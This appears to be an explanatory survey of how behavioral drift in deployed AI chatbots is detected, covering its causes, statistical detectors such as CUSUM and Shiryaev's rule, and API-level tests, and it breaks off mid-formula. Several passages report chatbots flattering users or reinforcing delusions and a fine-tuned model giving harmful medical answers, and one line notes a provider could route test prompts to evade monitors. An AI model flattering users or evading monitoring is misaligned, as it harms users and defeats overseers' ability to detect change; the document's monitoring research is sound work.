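# Detecting behavioral drift in deployed AI systems: human monitors and statistical detectors

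## What behavioral drift is and what a monitor must decide

Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how often a deployed AI system behaves in given ways, whatever the cause. A chatbot that flattered its users in 5% of replies until March and flatters them in 8% from April on has drifted. So has one that has begun to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. Most people reach them through a company, the provider, that runs the model on its own computers and can change the system at any time. Outsiders usually have to infer a change from the outputs, which vary from one request to the next even when the system stays the same. A monitor therefore has to decide whether a difference in outputs reflects a lasting change in behavior or only this ordinary variation.

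Researchers define drift differently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which takes the perspective of businesses that build on a provider's model, reserves the term for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, look for any systematic difference in the distribution of outputs, however small and whatever its cause. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) counts a shift only once it exceeds a threshold that depends on the behavior and the setting. In its example, the behavior is how often a model tells users to call for immediate medical help when that is appropriate, and the threshold is ten percentage points. A statistical test can establish that a rate has changed, but a person still has to decide how large a change matters.

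### Where drift comes from

The simplest cause of drift is a developer changing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs, without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 and March 16, 2026, the second to cut teaser-style phrasing. One name can also refer to two models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the August update gave people using GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT a new version, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the July version.

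The software and hardware that run a model can also change without retraining. Chauvin and colleagues mention new inference software, different graphics processors, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Routing, which automatically chooses the model that answers each request, can also change the behavior users see. In March 2026 OpenAI made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and did not list it in the model menu.

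The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the instructions, memory handling, tools and settings that turn it into a product. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) describes a deployed assistant as a chain in which a stale document or the wrong stored memory can make a good model give a bad answer. Instructions alone can do a lot of damage. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

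Settings deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its Standard and Light levels, and by mistake lowered the Extended level as well. It restored Extended on February 4. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much a setting of this kind can matter. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical answers, three quarters of them subtly harmful, and then asked it new medical questions. The model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with step-by-step reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money would have seen that increase even though the weights were identical.

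The last cause is a change in the users. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 2% of its replies to ordinary questions and in 20% of its replies to people in distress. If one message in six comes from someone in distress, the overall rate is 5%. If that share rises to one in three, the overall rate rises to 8%, even though the model, harness and settings are unchanged.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) divides the drift that providers cause into version drift, where the model's name still refers to the same model but the provider delivers it differently, and product drift, where the provider has replaced or removed the model behind the name. Nothing in the response reveals either kind. Drift affects users whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. For example, restoring last month's weights won't fix a faulty system prompt.

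### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured a case in which a chatbot's behavior drifted while its name stayed the same. The study looked at how chatbots respond to people who are sliding into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. A second model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and suggestible user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 opening messages on topics such as mania, vaccine contracts and weather control. An AI judge, a model that scores another model's outputs, marked each reply for four positive behaviors (pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer topics, referral to help) and four negative ones (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions, harmful advice), and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

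SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, had run the same 14 openings in mid-August 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5, on the model available through the API as gpt-5-chat-latest. Kirgis and colleagues ran them again under that name in early October. The model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior as positive in August, but in October positive behavior was ahead by the same order of magnitude.

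Faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates with the same openings. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, giving average scores of 5.05 for positive behavior and 1.95 for negative, a ratio below three to one. Only the AI judge graded the August conversations.

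The paper names no cause, but OpenAI's October 3 update to ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, and the update was meant to make that version respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies on a deliberately hard set of mental health conversations rises from 0.273 for the August model to 0.926 for the October one, and on emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976. If this update was the cause, the drift was an improvement that OpenAI had announced in its release notes, but it still made August's result useless to anyone relying on the model name. Two tests seven or eight weeks apart also cannot show which day the behavior changed, and a monitor needs that date to find the cause.

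### Sources of noise

Fourteen conversations are enough to reveal a reversal. For smaller shifts a monitor has to know how much the measurements move on their own.

Some of that movement is deliberate. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The probabilities also fluctuate, because they depend slightly on which other requests the computer is processing and on which machine handles the request. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next token fluctuated around their averages. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports running prompts 20 or 30 times on two models, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and calls the resulting variation "baseline behavioural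 drift". The name is misleading, since nothing lasting has changed. A baseline, which is the system's measured behavior in a period taken as normal, has to capture this noise.

The choice of test questions adds more variation. Any test uses a few dozen of the endless possible questions, and a different few dozen would give a different rate. Rewording the same questions helps less than it seems to, because answers to paraphrases of one question resemble each other. Kaplan put each of 30 questions in six paraphrases and, for this reason, counted the 180 answers as 30 pieces of evidence.

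The AI judge also makes mistakes. When Kaplan had one label the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Those categories were fairly clear-cut. On the vaguer ones that Kirgis and colleagues used, the two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and at 0.09 for harmful advice. Each human agreed more with the AI judge than with the other human. A judge that is always too lenient does little harm to a comparison over time, since most of the leniency cancels out. But if the judge's provider updates it halfway through, any change in leniency will look like drift in the model under test.

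A null test measures much of this noise directly by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Kaplan ran this test on 40 model configurations. On questions about whether the model would seek resources it did not need, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points.

No such test exists for complaints, where the noise comes from who chooses to complain. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of practitioners at workshops held by the US standards agency NIST. One participant expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys, and another observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A newspaper story can therefore increase complaints even if the model hasn't changed.

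### Who monitors, and what they can see

The provider has the most information because it knows what it changed and when, and it can monitor all the traffic. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. But a provider's measurements can conflict. Before the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor in simulated conversations, while experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

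A business customer sees all of its own prompts and the replies, but knows the model behind them only by name. Facchini points out that this is awkward because the customer is responsible for a system that it does not change itself and does not see changing.

Outside researchers can send whatever test questions they like, and they can sometimes get token probabilities as well as text. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return these probabilities on request. However, the system researchers reach through an API may differ from the one the public uses. In the human grading by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o scored 12.70 for negative behavior through the API and 7.40 in the ChatGPT product.

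Regulators mostly see audits, which describe a system only on the day it was tested. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of AI hiring tools. To test how long audit results stay valid, Facchini audited four models in September 2025 by having them make venture investment decisions about founders who differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different.

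Users see the whole product, including the harness, under real conditions, but only in their own conversations. Hardly any of them keep a record of how it normally behaves.

### False alarms and delays

All of these monitors can make two kinds of error. They can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing has changed. Engineers then look for a fault that does not exist and have less reason to believe the next alarm. Monitors can also report a real change late or miss it entirely. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay, during which people keep using the altered system.

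An example shows how reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A company samples 200 of its chatbot's replies every day and scores them for some unwanted behavior. The baseline rate is 5%, so an average day yields 10 bad replies. If the replies are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count, a measure of its spread, is the square root of 200 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3.1. One day the true rate rises to 8%, which raises the average to 16 bad replies a day.

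Suppose today's count is 16. That is the average at the higher rate, but a count of 16 or more also occurs about once every three weeks at the old rate. A count of exactly 16 is roughly five times as probable under the new rate as under the old. If the company began the day thinking there was a 1% chance that the rate had already risen, the count should raise that to only about 5%. Low counts are also inconclusive, because even after the rise, about one day in 14 brings 10 bad replies or fewer and looks normal.

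The company might set a rule to raise the alarm whenever a day's count reaches a certain number. The table shows what would happen under three such rules.

| Alarm at a count of | Average time between false alarms at 5% | Chance of an alarm per day at 8% | Average wait for an alarm after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 days | 82% | 1.2 days |
| 16 | 23 days | 54% | 1.9 days |
| 20 | 375 days | 18% | 5.6 days |

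The lowest threshold catches the rise almost at once but gives a false alarm every week. The highest gives about one false alarm a year but takes most of a week to catch the worse behavior. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. More data reduces both. With 800 replies a day, the averages would be 40 and 64, almost four standard deviations apart instead of almost two. But scoring more replies costs money, and real counts can vary more than the formula allows, because a single news event can send hundreds of people to the same topic.

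A rule that ignores earlier days' counts also misses information that the same 200 replies could provide, and views differ on who should extract it. One view is that statistical detectors should decide, because an operator can set their rate of false alarms in advance. CUSUM, for example, adds up the evidence from day to day. Another view is that experienced people should decide, because they can notice a change that nobody thought to measure and can tell whether it matters. A third is that detectors and people should divide the work of finding and confirming drift, each doing the part they do better.

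## The case for statistical detectors: the theory of quickest detection

A detector with a daily threshold of 16 raises no alarm after two consecutive counts of 15, even though two such counts are more suspicious than one. Quickest detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to combine counts from successive days. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces it to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and dates its efficient procedures to the 1950s and 1960s. The field's strongest argument for letting a detector decide is a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, no other rule reports a change sooner without raising more false alarms.

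Observations arrive one at a time. They follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment, called the regime shift or change point, and a different one from then on. In the running example, the two distributions are a 5% and an 8% rate of bad replies. After each observation, the monitor decides whether to raise the alarm or wait for more data, using only the data so far. The aim is to detect the shift as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms within a given limit.

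The main solutions all use the likelihood ratio, L, which is how much more probable an observation is if the change has happened than if it has not. L is 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, for a bad reply and 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968, for a good one. The ratios of independent replies multiply, which gives the factor of about five for a day with 16 bad replies. Adding natural logarithms is easier, with each bad reply contributing +0.470 and each good one −0.032. The total for a day is positive, which is evidence for a change, if 13 or more replies are bad, and negative, which is evidence against it, if 12 or fewer are.

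### Shiryaev's rule

In 1963 the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the problem for a monitor who can say how often changes happen. The monitor has to supply the transition probability, q, which is the chance that the regime shifts in any one period. Each day it then updates the odds of a change, meaning the probability that the shift has happened divided by the probability that it has not:

new odds = (old odds + q) / (1 − q) × L

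The fraction allows for the chance that the shift happened since the last update, and multiplying by L brings in the new day's evidence. Karunamuni and Zhang, in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarize Shiryaev's result that the best rule is to raise an alarm as soon as the probability of a change exceeds a fixed level. If that level is 95%, an alarm has at most a 5% chance of being false.

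Suppose the company expects a change about once in 100 days, so that q is 1%, and then counts 16 bad replies on each of five days. The probability that a change has happened starts at zero and rises over the five days to 5%, 24%, 62%, 89% and 98%. If the company expects a change only once in 1,000 days, the same counts give 0.5%, 3%, 14%, 45% and 80%. Both answers are correct for their values of q, which is why experiments on human judgment of change can use this rule as a benchmark. A business customer will find q hard to choose, because it doesn't know how often its provider alters the system without saying so.

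### Page's CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule in 1954 that does without q. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps one running number, S, and updates it with each observation:

S = max(0, S + log L)

The rule raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold, h. S tends to fall before the change, by about 1.4 a day in the example, and to rise after it, by about 1.6 a day. Without the reset to zero, 100 normal days would take the sum to about −140, and after a real change it would need nearly three months to get back to zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), explains the reset in another way. At any time, S equals the evidence for a change counted from whichever past starting date makes that evidence strongest, so the rule keeps a running estimate of when the change happened.

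The table shows both rules applied to eight days of invented data. The true rate is 5% on days 1 to 4 and 8% from day 5 on. Shiryaev's rule uses a q of 1%.

| Day | Bad replies | log L for the day | CUSUM sum | Probability of a change (Shiryaev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.90 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 14 | +0.61 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | −0.89 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 10 | −1.40 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 17 | +2.12 | 2.12 | 12% |
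| 6 | 13 | +0.11 | 2.23 | 14% |
| 7 | 18 | +2.62 | 4.85 | 70% |
| 8 | 15 | +1.11 | 5.96 | 88% |

With a threshold of 5.9, CUSUM raises the alarm on day 8, the fourth day of the new regime. No day up to then had reached 20 bad replies, so the daily rule that gives one false alarm a year would not yet have detected the change. Shiryaev's rule with a 95% level would raise the alarm on day 9 at the earliest.

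CUSUM can also detect changes that nobody would see on a chart. Xie and colleagues simulated 500 draws from a bell curve centered on zero and then moved the center by a tenth of a standard deviation. The plotted points look the same before and after. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change, while a threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at observation 112. This was a single lucky run, since the average delay for a shift this small is around 200 observations at a threshold of 2.

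### Why a threshold of log 365 is safe

The threshold of 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365, guarantees that when nothing changes, the detector runs for an average of at least 365 days before a false alarm. This average is called the average run length. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove guarantees of this kind with a betting argument only a few lines long.

A gambler could put down a new dollar every morning and bet it, reply by reply, on the rate of bad replies having risen from 5% to 8%. A bad reply multiplies the stake by 1.6 and a good one by 0.968. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968, which is exactly 1 before rounding, so the bets are fair. The gambler keeps betting each dollar and its winnings until the alarm. Because the bets are fair, the total at the alarm must on average equal the money put in, which is a dollar for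 each day that has passed. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $365, the average time to a false alarm must therefore be at least 365 days.

The gambler's total is a well-known detector called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which is the limit of Shiryaev's rule as q approaches zero. CUSUM tracks only the gambler's most valuable bet. That bet cannot be worth more than the total, so CUSUM with the same threshold never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts, and the guarantee also holds for CUSUM.

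The guarantee in the example is very conservative. A standard approximation puts the true average run length at roughly five years for a threshold of 5.9. An operator who knows the baseline well could lower the threshold to about 4.3 and still get only one false alarm a year on average. The time to a false alarm is close to exponentially distributed, so a detector with an average run length of 365 days has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in its first 365 days.

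### Lorden's criterion and the proof of optimality

To call a detector the best possible, we need a way to measure its delay, which depends on what came before the change. If a few unlucky days have already taken the sum to 5, the alarm will follow a real change almost at once. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged detectors by their worst case, the average delay under the history and date of change that make it longest. By this criterion, the best detector has the smallest worst-case delay among all those with a required average run length. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero.

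Lorden showed that when false alarms have to be very rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay is approximately

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

and that no detector can do better to this order of accuracy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log L per observation once the change has happened. It puts a number on diagnosticity, which is how strongly one observation separates the old regime from the new one. In the example D is 0.0081 per reply, or 1.62 per day, and the formula gives 5.9/1.62, or about 3.7 days.

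The formula keeps only the leading term, so it gives only a rough estimate of the delay. Shin and colleagues prove an upper limit that doesn't rely on this approximation, and in the example that limit is about 6 days. The actual average delay is about 4.4 days at a threshold of 5.9 and about 3.4 days at a threshold of 4.3.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so going from one false alarm a year to one a decade adds only about 1.4 days. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. For a rise from 5% to 6.5%, half the size of the original, the formula gives a delay of almost 14 days.

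Lorden's result left open whether another rule might beat CUSUM when the permitted rate of false alarms is not tiny. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, whatever the limit on false alarms. Xie and colleagues note that the proof is for a slightly modified CUSUM, which resets a negative sum to zero before adding the next observation instead of after. With a positive threshold, the two versions raise the alarm at the same time.

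The result depends on the criterion, and Lorden's is pessimistic. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* instead averages the delay over every history with no false alarm before the change. Xie and colleagues report that, under this criterion, the procedures proved to come closest to the best possible delay are modified versions of Shiryaev–Roberts with a specially chosen starting point. CUSUM's delay has the same leading term as the best possible delay.

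The theory also offers a way to reduce the cost of scoring replies. Xie and colleagues describe a version of Shiryaev's rule that skips observations while the evidence for a change is weak. With data that follow a bell curve and a moderate limit on false alarms, this version cut the cost of observations by more than half and lengthened the detection delay by no more than 10%.

### The cost of a fresh test every day

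Many teams would monitor a chatbot by running a significance test each morning on the previous day's replies. At the usual 5% level, this is the daily rule with a threshold of 16. That level is reasonable for a single test, but repeating the test daily gives a false alarm every 20 days on average, or slightly less often here because counts are whole numbers. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 74%. The test also misses the rise to 8% on nearly half the days after it happens.

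Raising the threshold to 20 solves the false-alarm problem, but detecting the drift then takes 5.6 days on average. CUSUM takes about 3.4 days at the same false-alarm rate, so it cuts the delay by more than a third using the same replies.

A daily test on the likelihood ratio is a form of the Shewhart chart, a standard tool in factories. Xie and colleagues report that it gives the best chance of catching a change on the day it happens. That is good enough for large changes. If the rate of bad replies jumped to 15%, the rule with a threshold of 20 would catch it the same day about 98% of the time. CUSUM is most useful for small, persistent changes.

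### When the distributions are unknown

The proofs assume that the monitor knows both distributions exactly. Nobody knows in advance what a model will do after an update, so the 8% in the example is a design choice. In a CUSUM designed for 8%, the sum rises on average only if the true rate is above about 6.4%. If the rate rises to 6% and stays there, the sum keeps falling on average and the alarm may take weeks, a delay that a rise to 15% would not cause.

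One remedy is the generalized likelihood ratio. The detector tries every possible new rate with every possible starting date and uses the combination that fits the data best, so the new rate doesn't have to be fixed beforehand. Xie and colleagues point out that this usually rules out a simple daily update. The detector has to keep the whole history in memory, and the computation grows with it. Detectors can limit the search to a recent window, but as Shin and colleagues observe, the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

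A simpler option is to average. The company could run three of the gambler's schemes side by side, designed for rates of 6.5%, 8% and 12%, and raise the alarm when their average reaches 365. The guarantee on false alarms still holds because an average of fair bets is a fair bet. It would not hold in general if the company used the largest of the three instead. If the true rate is 8%, the scheme designed for 8% has to reach at most three times its old threshold, which, by Lorden's formula, adds at most about 0.7 days to the delay.

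An error in the baseline matters more. Suppose the normal rate is 6% but the company measured it as 5%, an unremarkable error with a baseline of 500 replies. The CUSUM with a threshold of 5.9 would then give a false alarm about every seven weeks instead of every five years. The 365-day guarantee fails because the gambler's bets are no longer fair. Mei (2006) addresses this kind of uncertainty in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* by reversing the problem. Mei fixes an acceptable delay for detecting a particular change, then tries to make false alarms as rare as possible across the baselines that might be true.

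### Dependent replies and gradual changes

The basic theory also assumes independent observations, but a chatbot's replies are often related. T. L. Lai extended the theory to such data, in work reviewed in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025). The detector replaces each likelihood ratio with one that takes earlier observations into account, and under suitable conditions a formula like Lorden's still holds. This works only if someone can specify how each observation depends on the earlier ones, and few people could do that for a chatbot's traffic.

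Shin and colleagues do without such a model. They define an e-detector as any non-negative running score whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected time elapsed under any stopping rule. The gambler's table is one example. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 365 then guarantees an average of at least 365 periods between false alarms, by the same argument as before. For yes-or-no outcomes, the observations may depend on one another and the rate may vary from day to day, as long as the chance of a bad reply, given everything seen so far, never exceeds the baseline.

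That last condition can make detection slower. If the rate of bad replies normally varies between 4% and 6%, the company has to set its baseline at 6% to keep the guarantee. This narrows the gap to 8%, so Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 9 days instead of 3.7.

Shin and colleagues test the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team whose results varied too much for a simple model. They treat an average points difference of −1 or worse as normal and look for a change to better than +1. Their only other assumption is that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. With a threshold that guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector finds an improvement during the 2014–15 season. The example demonstrates the method well, but it is an odd choice because the star player LeBron James had rejoined the team in 2014, so fans who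 followed the news had reason to expect an improvement before the season began.

Finally, the classical theory assumes one abrupt change that lasts. A provider might move its users to a new version over a week, or introduce a fault and repair it two days later. In two days the example's sum rises by only about 3.2 on average, so such a short fault will often end before any alarm. Xie and colleagues describe variants of CUSUM for changes that pass through several temporary phases before settling. These variants search over the unknown lengths of the phases as well as the date of the change, and can still update with each observation.

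### Bets on what has changed

All these detectors track a number that someone has to choose beforehand. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues try to relax that requirement in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (October 2026). They describe a trade-off in monitoring text and images between a narrow measure, which is sensitive to the change it was built for but may miss all others, and a broad measure, which covers more kinds of change but reacts more slowly to each. Choosing the measure after looking at the data would normally make it impossible to control false alarms, because any two batches of text differ in some respect.

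Betting offers a way around this. Before each new observation, the detector can use all earlier observations to choose a scoring function that should be high for changed data and low for unchanged data. The payoff is the new observation's score minus the average score on a calibration set, a fixed sample from before the change. Because the detector chooses the function before seeing the observation, no strategy wins on average if nothing has changed, however often it switches functions. Steady winnings are therefore evidence of a change. The calibration set only approximates the old distribution, so Zhou and colleagues can prove their guarantee only in the limit of a large set. In simulations, a set of 30 was usually enough.

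They tested several betting strategies. One works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or image. Another prompts a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for yes-or-no questions that might separate recent observations from older ones. An ensemble averages the two. They compared these strategies with monitors that used fixed measures, including one that used a written description of the true change. They ran each strategy on 100 simulated streams, or 30 if it involved the language model.

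In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-writing strategy detected this change faster than the other strategies, and only slightly slower than a monitor built with knowledge of the data from both regimes. The fixed monitor with the written description was surprisingly slow, because a phrase about ambiance was a poor guide to how the embeddings of such reviews differ from those of other reviews. The ensemble was fastest in both tests on bird photographs, where the share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one and the share showing white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in the other.

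The last test used a real deployment at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct. The vendor updated the scribe's model on February 25, 2026 without explaining what had changed. The data were 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive strategies again beat the fixed monitors. This time the ensemble and the embeddings did best, probably because the update had changed the notes as a whole. The questions were slower to detect the change but more useful to the hospital's staff. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%, and rheumatologists also reported that the notes had become tidier. A stream of scribe notes cost a median of $13.59 in language model fees, and the other streams cost between $1.64 and $3.42.

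These results are encouraging for large changes. The artificial shifts were between 36 and 65 percentage points, more than ten times as large as the shift in the running example. At a rate of 5%, a calibration set of 30 replies would contain only one or two bad ones. The method also assumes independent observations and a language model that answers its own questions the same way from week to week. If the provider changes that model, the monitor may report drift in the deployed system when there is none. Zhou and colleagues add that the questions can detect something that merely accompanies the real cause, so an expert still has to interpret the alarm.

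### What to measure

Moustakides's proof concerns how quickly a change can be detected in a given stream of numbers, not which numbers to monitor. A CUSUM that counts flattering replies is optimal for detecting a rise in flattery, but it will stay near zero while the chatbot starts inventing legal citations.

The obvious answer is to watch more behaviors, and this adds less delay than one might expect because the delay in Lorden's formula grows with the logarithm of the average run length. Twenty independent detectors that each give one false alarm a year would together give one about every 18 days. To bring the total back to one a year, each detector needs an average run length of 20 years, which adds 1.9 days to the delay in the running example. A thousand detectors would add 4.3 days for the same total. Someone still has to score every reply for every behavior, which may be a much larger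 burden than the added delay.

Drift is harder to detect in a behavior that nobody chose to monitor. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, harmful medical answers jumped. A monitor that counted those answers would have caught the change within a day, while one that counted only flattery could have run for years without an alarm.

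## What statistical tests detect in language models served through an API

Outsiders who monitor a model usually send their tests to an endpoint, the internet address where a provider's API serves the model. They can measure a specific behavior or test whether the outputs have changed in any way, which doesn't require guessing in advance what will go wrong. Either way, they first collect a baseline sample of outputs, then later send the same prompts again and calculate how much the new outputs differ from the baseline.

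The distance between a model's old and new outputs is rarely zero, so the monitor needs to know how much of it noise could produce. Several methods estimate this with a permutation test. The monitor pools the old and new outputs, splits them at random into two groups, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which outputs came first, so the real distance should be similar to the random ones. If the monitor reports a change only when fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the real one, an unchanged model has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

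### Behavioral shift auditing

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, measure a chosen behavior. Their test compares a baseline model, such as a version that has passed a safety audit, with the current one:

1. Both models answer the same prompt.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. A small neural network converts each score into a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It has learned from earlier prompts to give the baseline's scores higher values than the current model's.
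4. The test multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 plus the baseline's value minus the current model's value.
5. The test reports a change if the total reaches 20.

If the two models behave alike, the difference in step 4 averages zero, so each step is a fair bet, like those behind CUSUM's guarantee. A single dollar staked on fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to $20, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many prompts the auditor uses. CUSUM eventually gives a false alarm. But this test's running total lacks CUSUM's reset, so the test is better for comparing two versions than for watching one endpoint for months.

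Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and saved ten versions of each model along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

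An auditor can also allow a tolerance, ε, by dividing the multiplier in step 4 by e^ε. The total then grows only if the distance between the two models' scores exceeds ε. Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the distance they measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test consistently detected five versions that they had fine-tuned on apparently harmless tasks. All five had become more toxic. One of them, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

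### Log probability tracking

Scoring hundreds of replies is too expensive to do every hour. The method Chauvin and colleagues call log probability tracking needs only one token per request. Some providers return each token with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The monitor sends the prompt "x" in ten separate requests for the baseline and in ten more later, then averages each token's log probability over each set of ten. The distance between the two sets is the absolute difference between these averages, averaged across tokens. A permutation test then checks whether that distance is larger than chance would be expected to produce if the model had not changed.

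Log probabilities contain much more information than text. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 30% to 31%. A monitor who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 33,000 from before the update and 33,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. With log probabilities, the monitor sees the shift directly and only has to average out small fluctuations. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because most updates change all of a model's weights, which affects its output on almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only about 1% better than a single letter.

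Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest fine-tuning change is one training step on one example. The fine-tuning examples are ordinary conversations with GPT-4, so the changes are realistic and hard to notice. Applying the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters produced 290 altered versions.

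In the table, AUC is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a larger distance than a test on the original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Data for each test | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One token in reply to "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
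| Algebra benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions. It has a clearer advantage in cost and in detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and model equality testing required half. It also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

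A test with an AUC of 0.915 would not be accurate enough to use on its own for hourly alarms, since even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring CUSUM as an alternative.

Providers can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider could in principle recognize the test prompts and send them to the old model.

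### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer.

Their theory explains why such prompts are so sensitive at low temperatures. If the model's raw score for one token exceeds its score for the other by g, and no other token comes close, the probability of the first token at temperature T is

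1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

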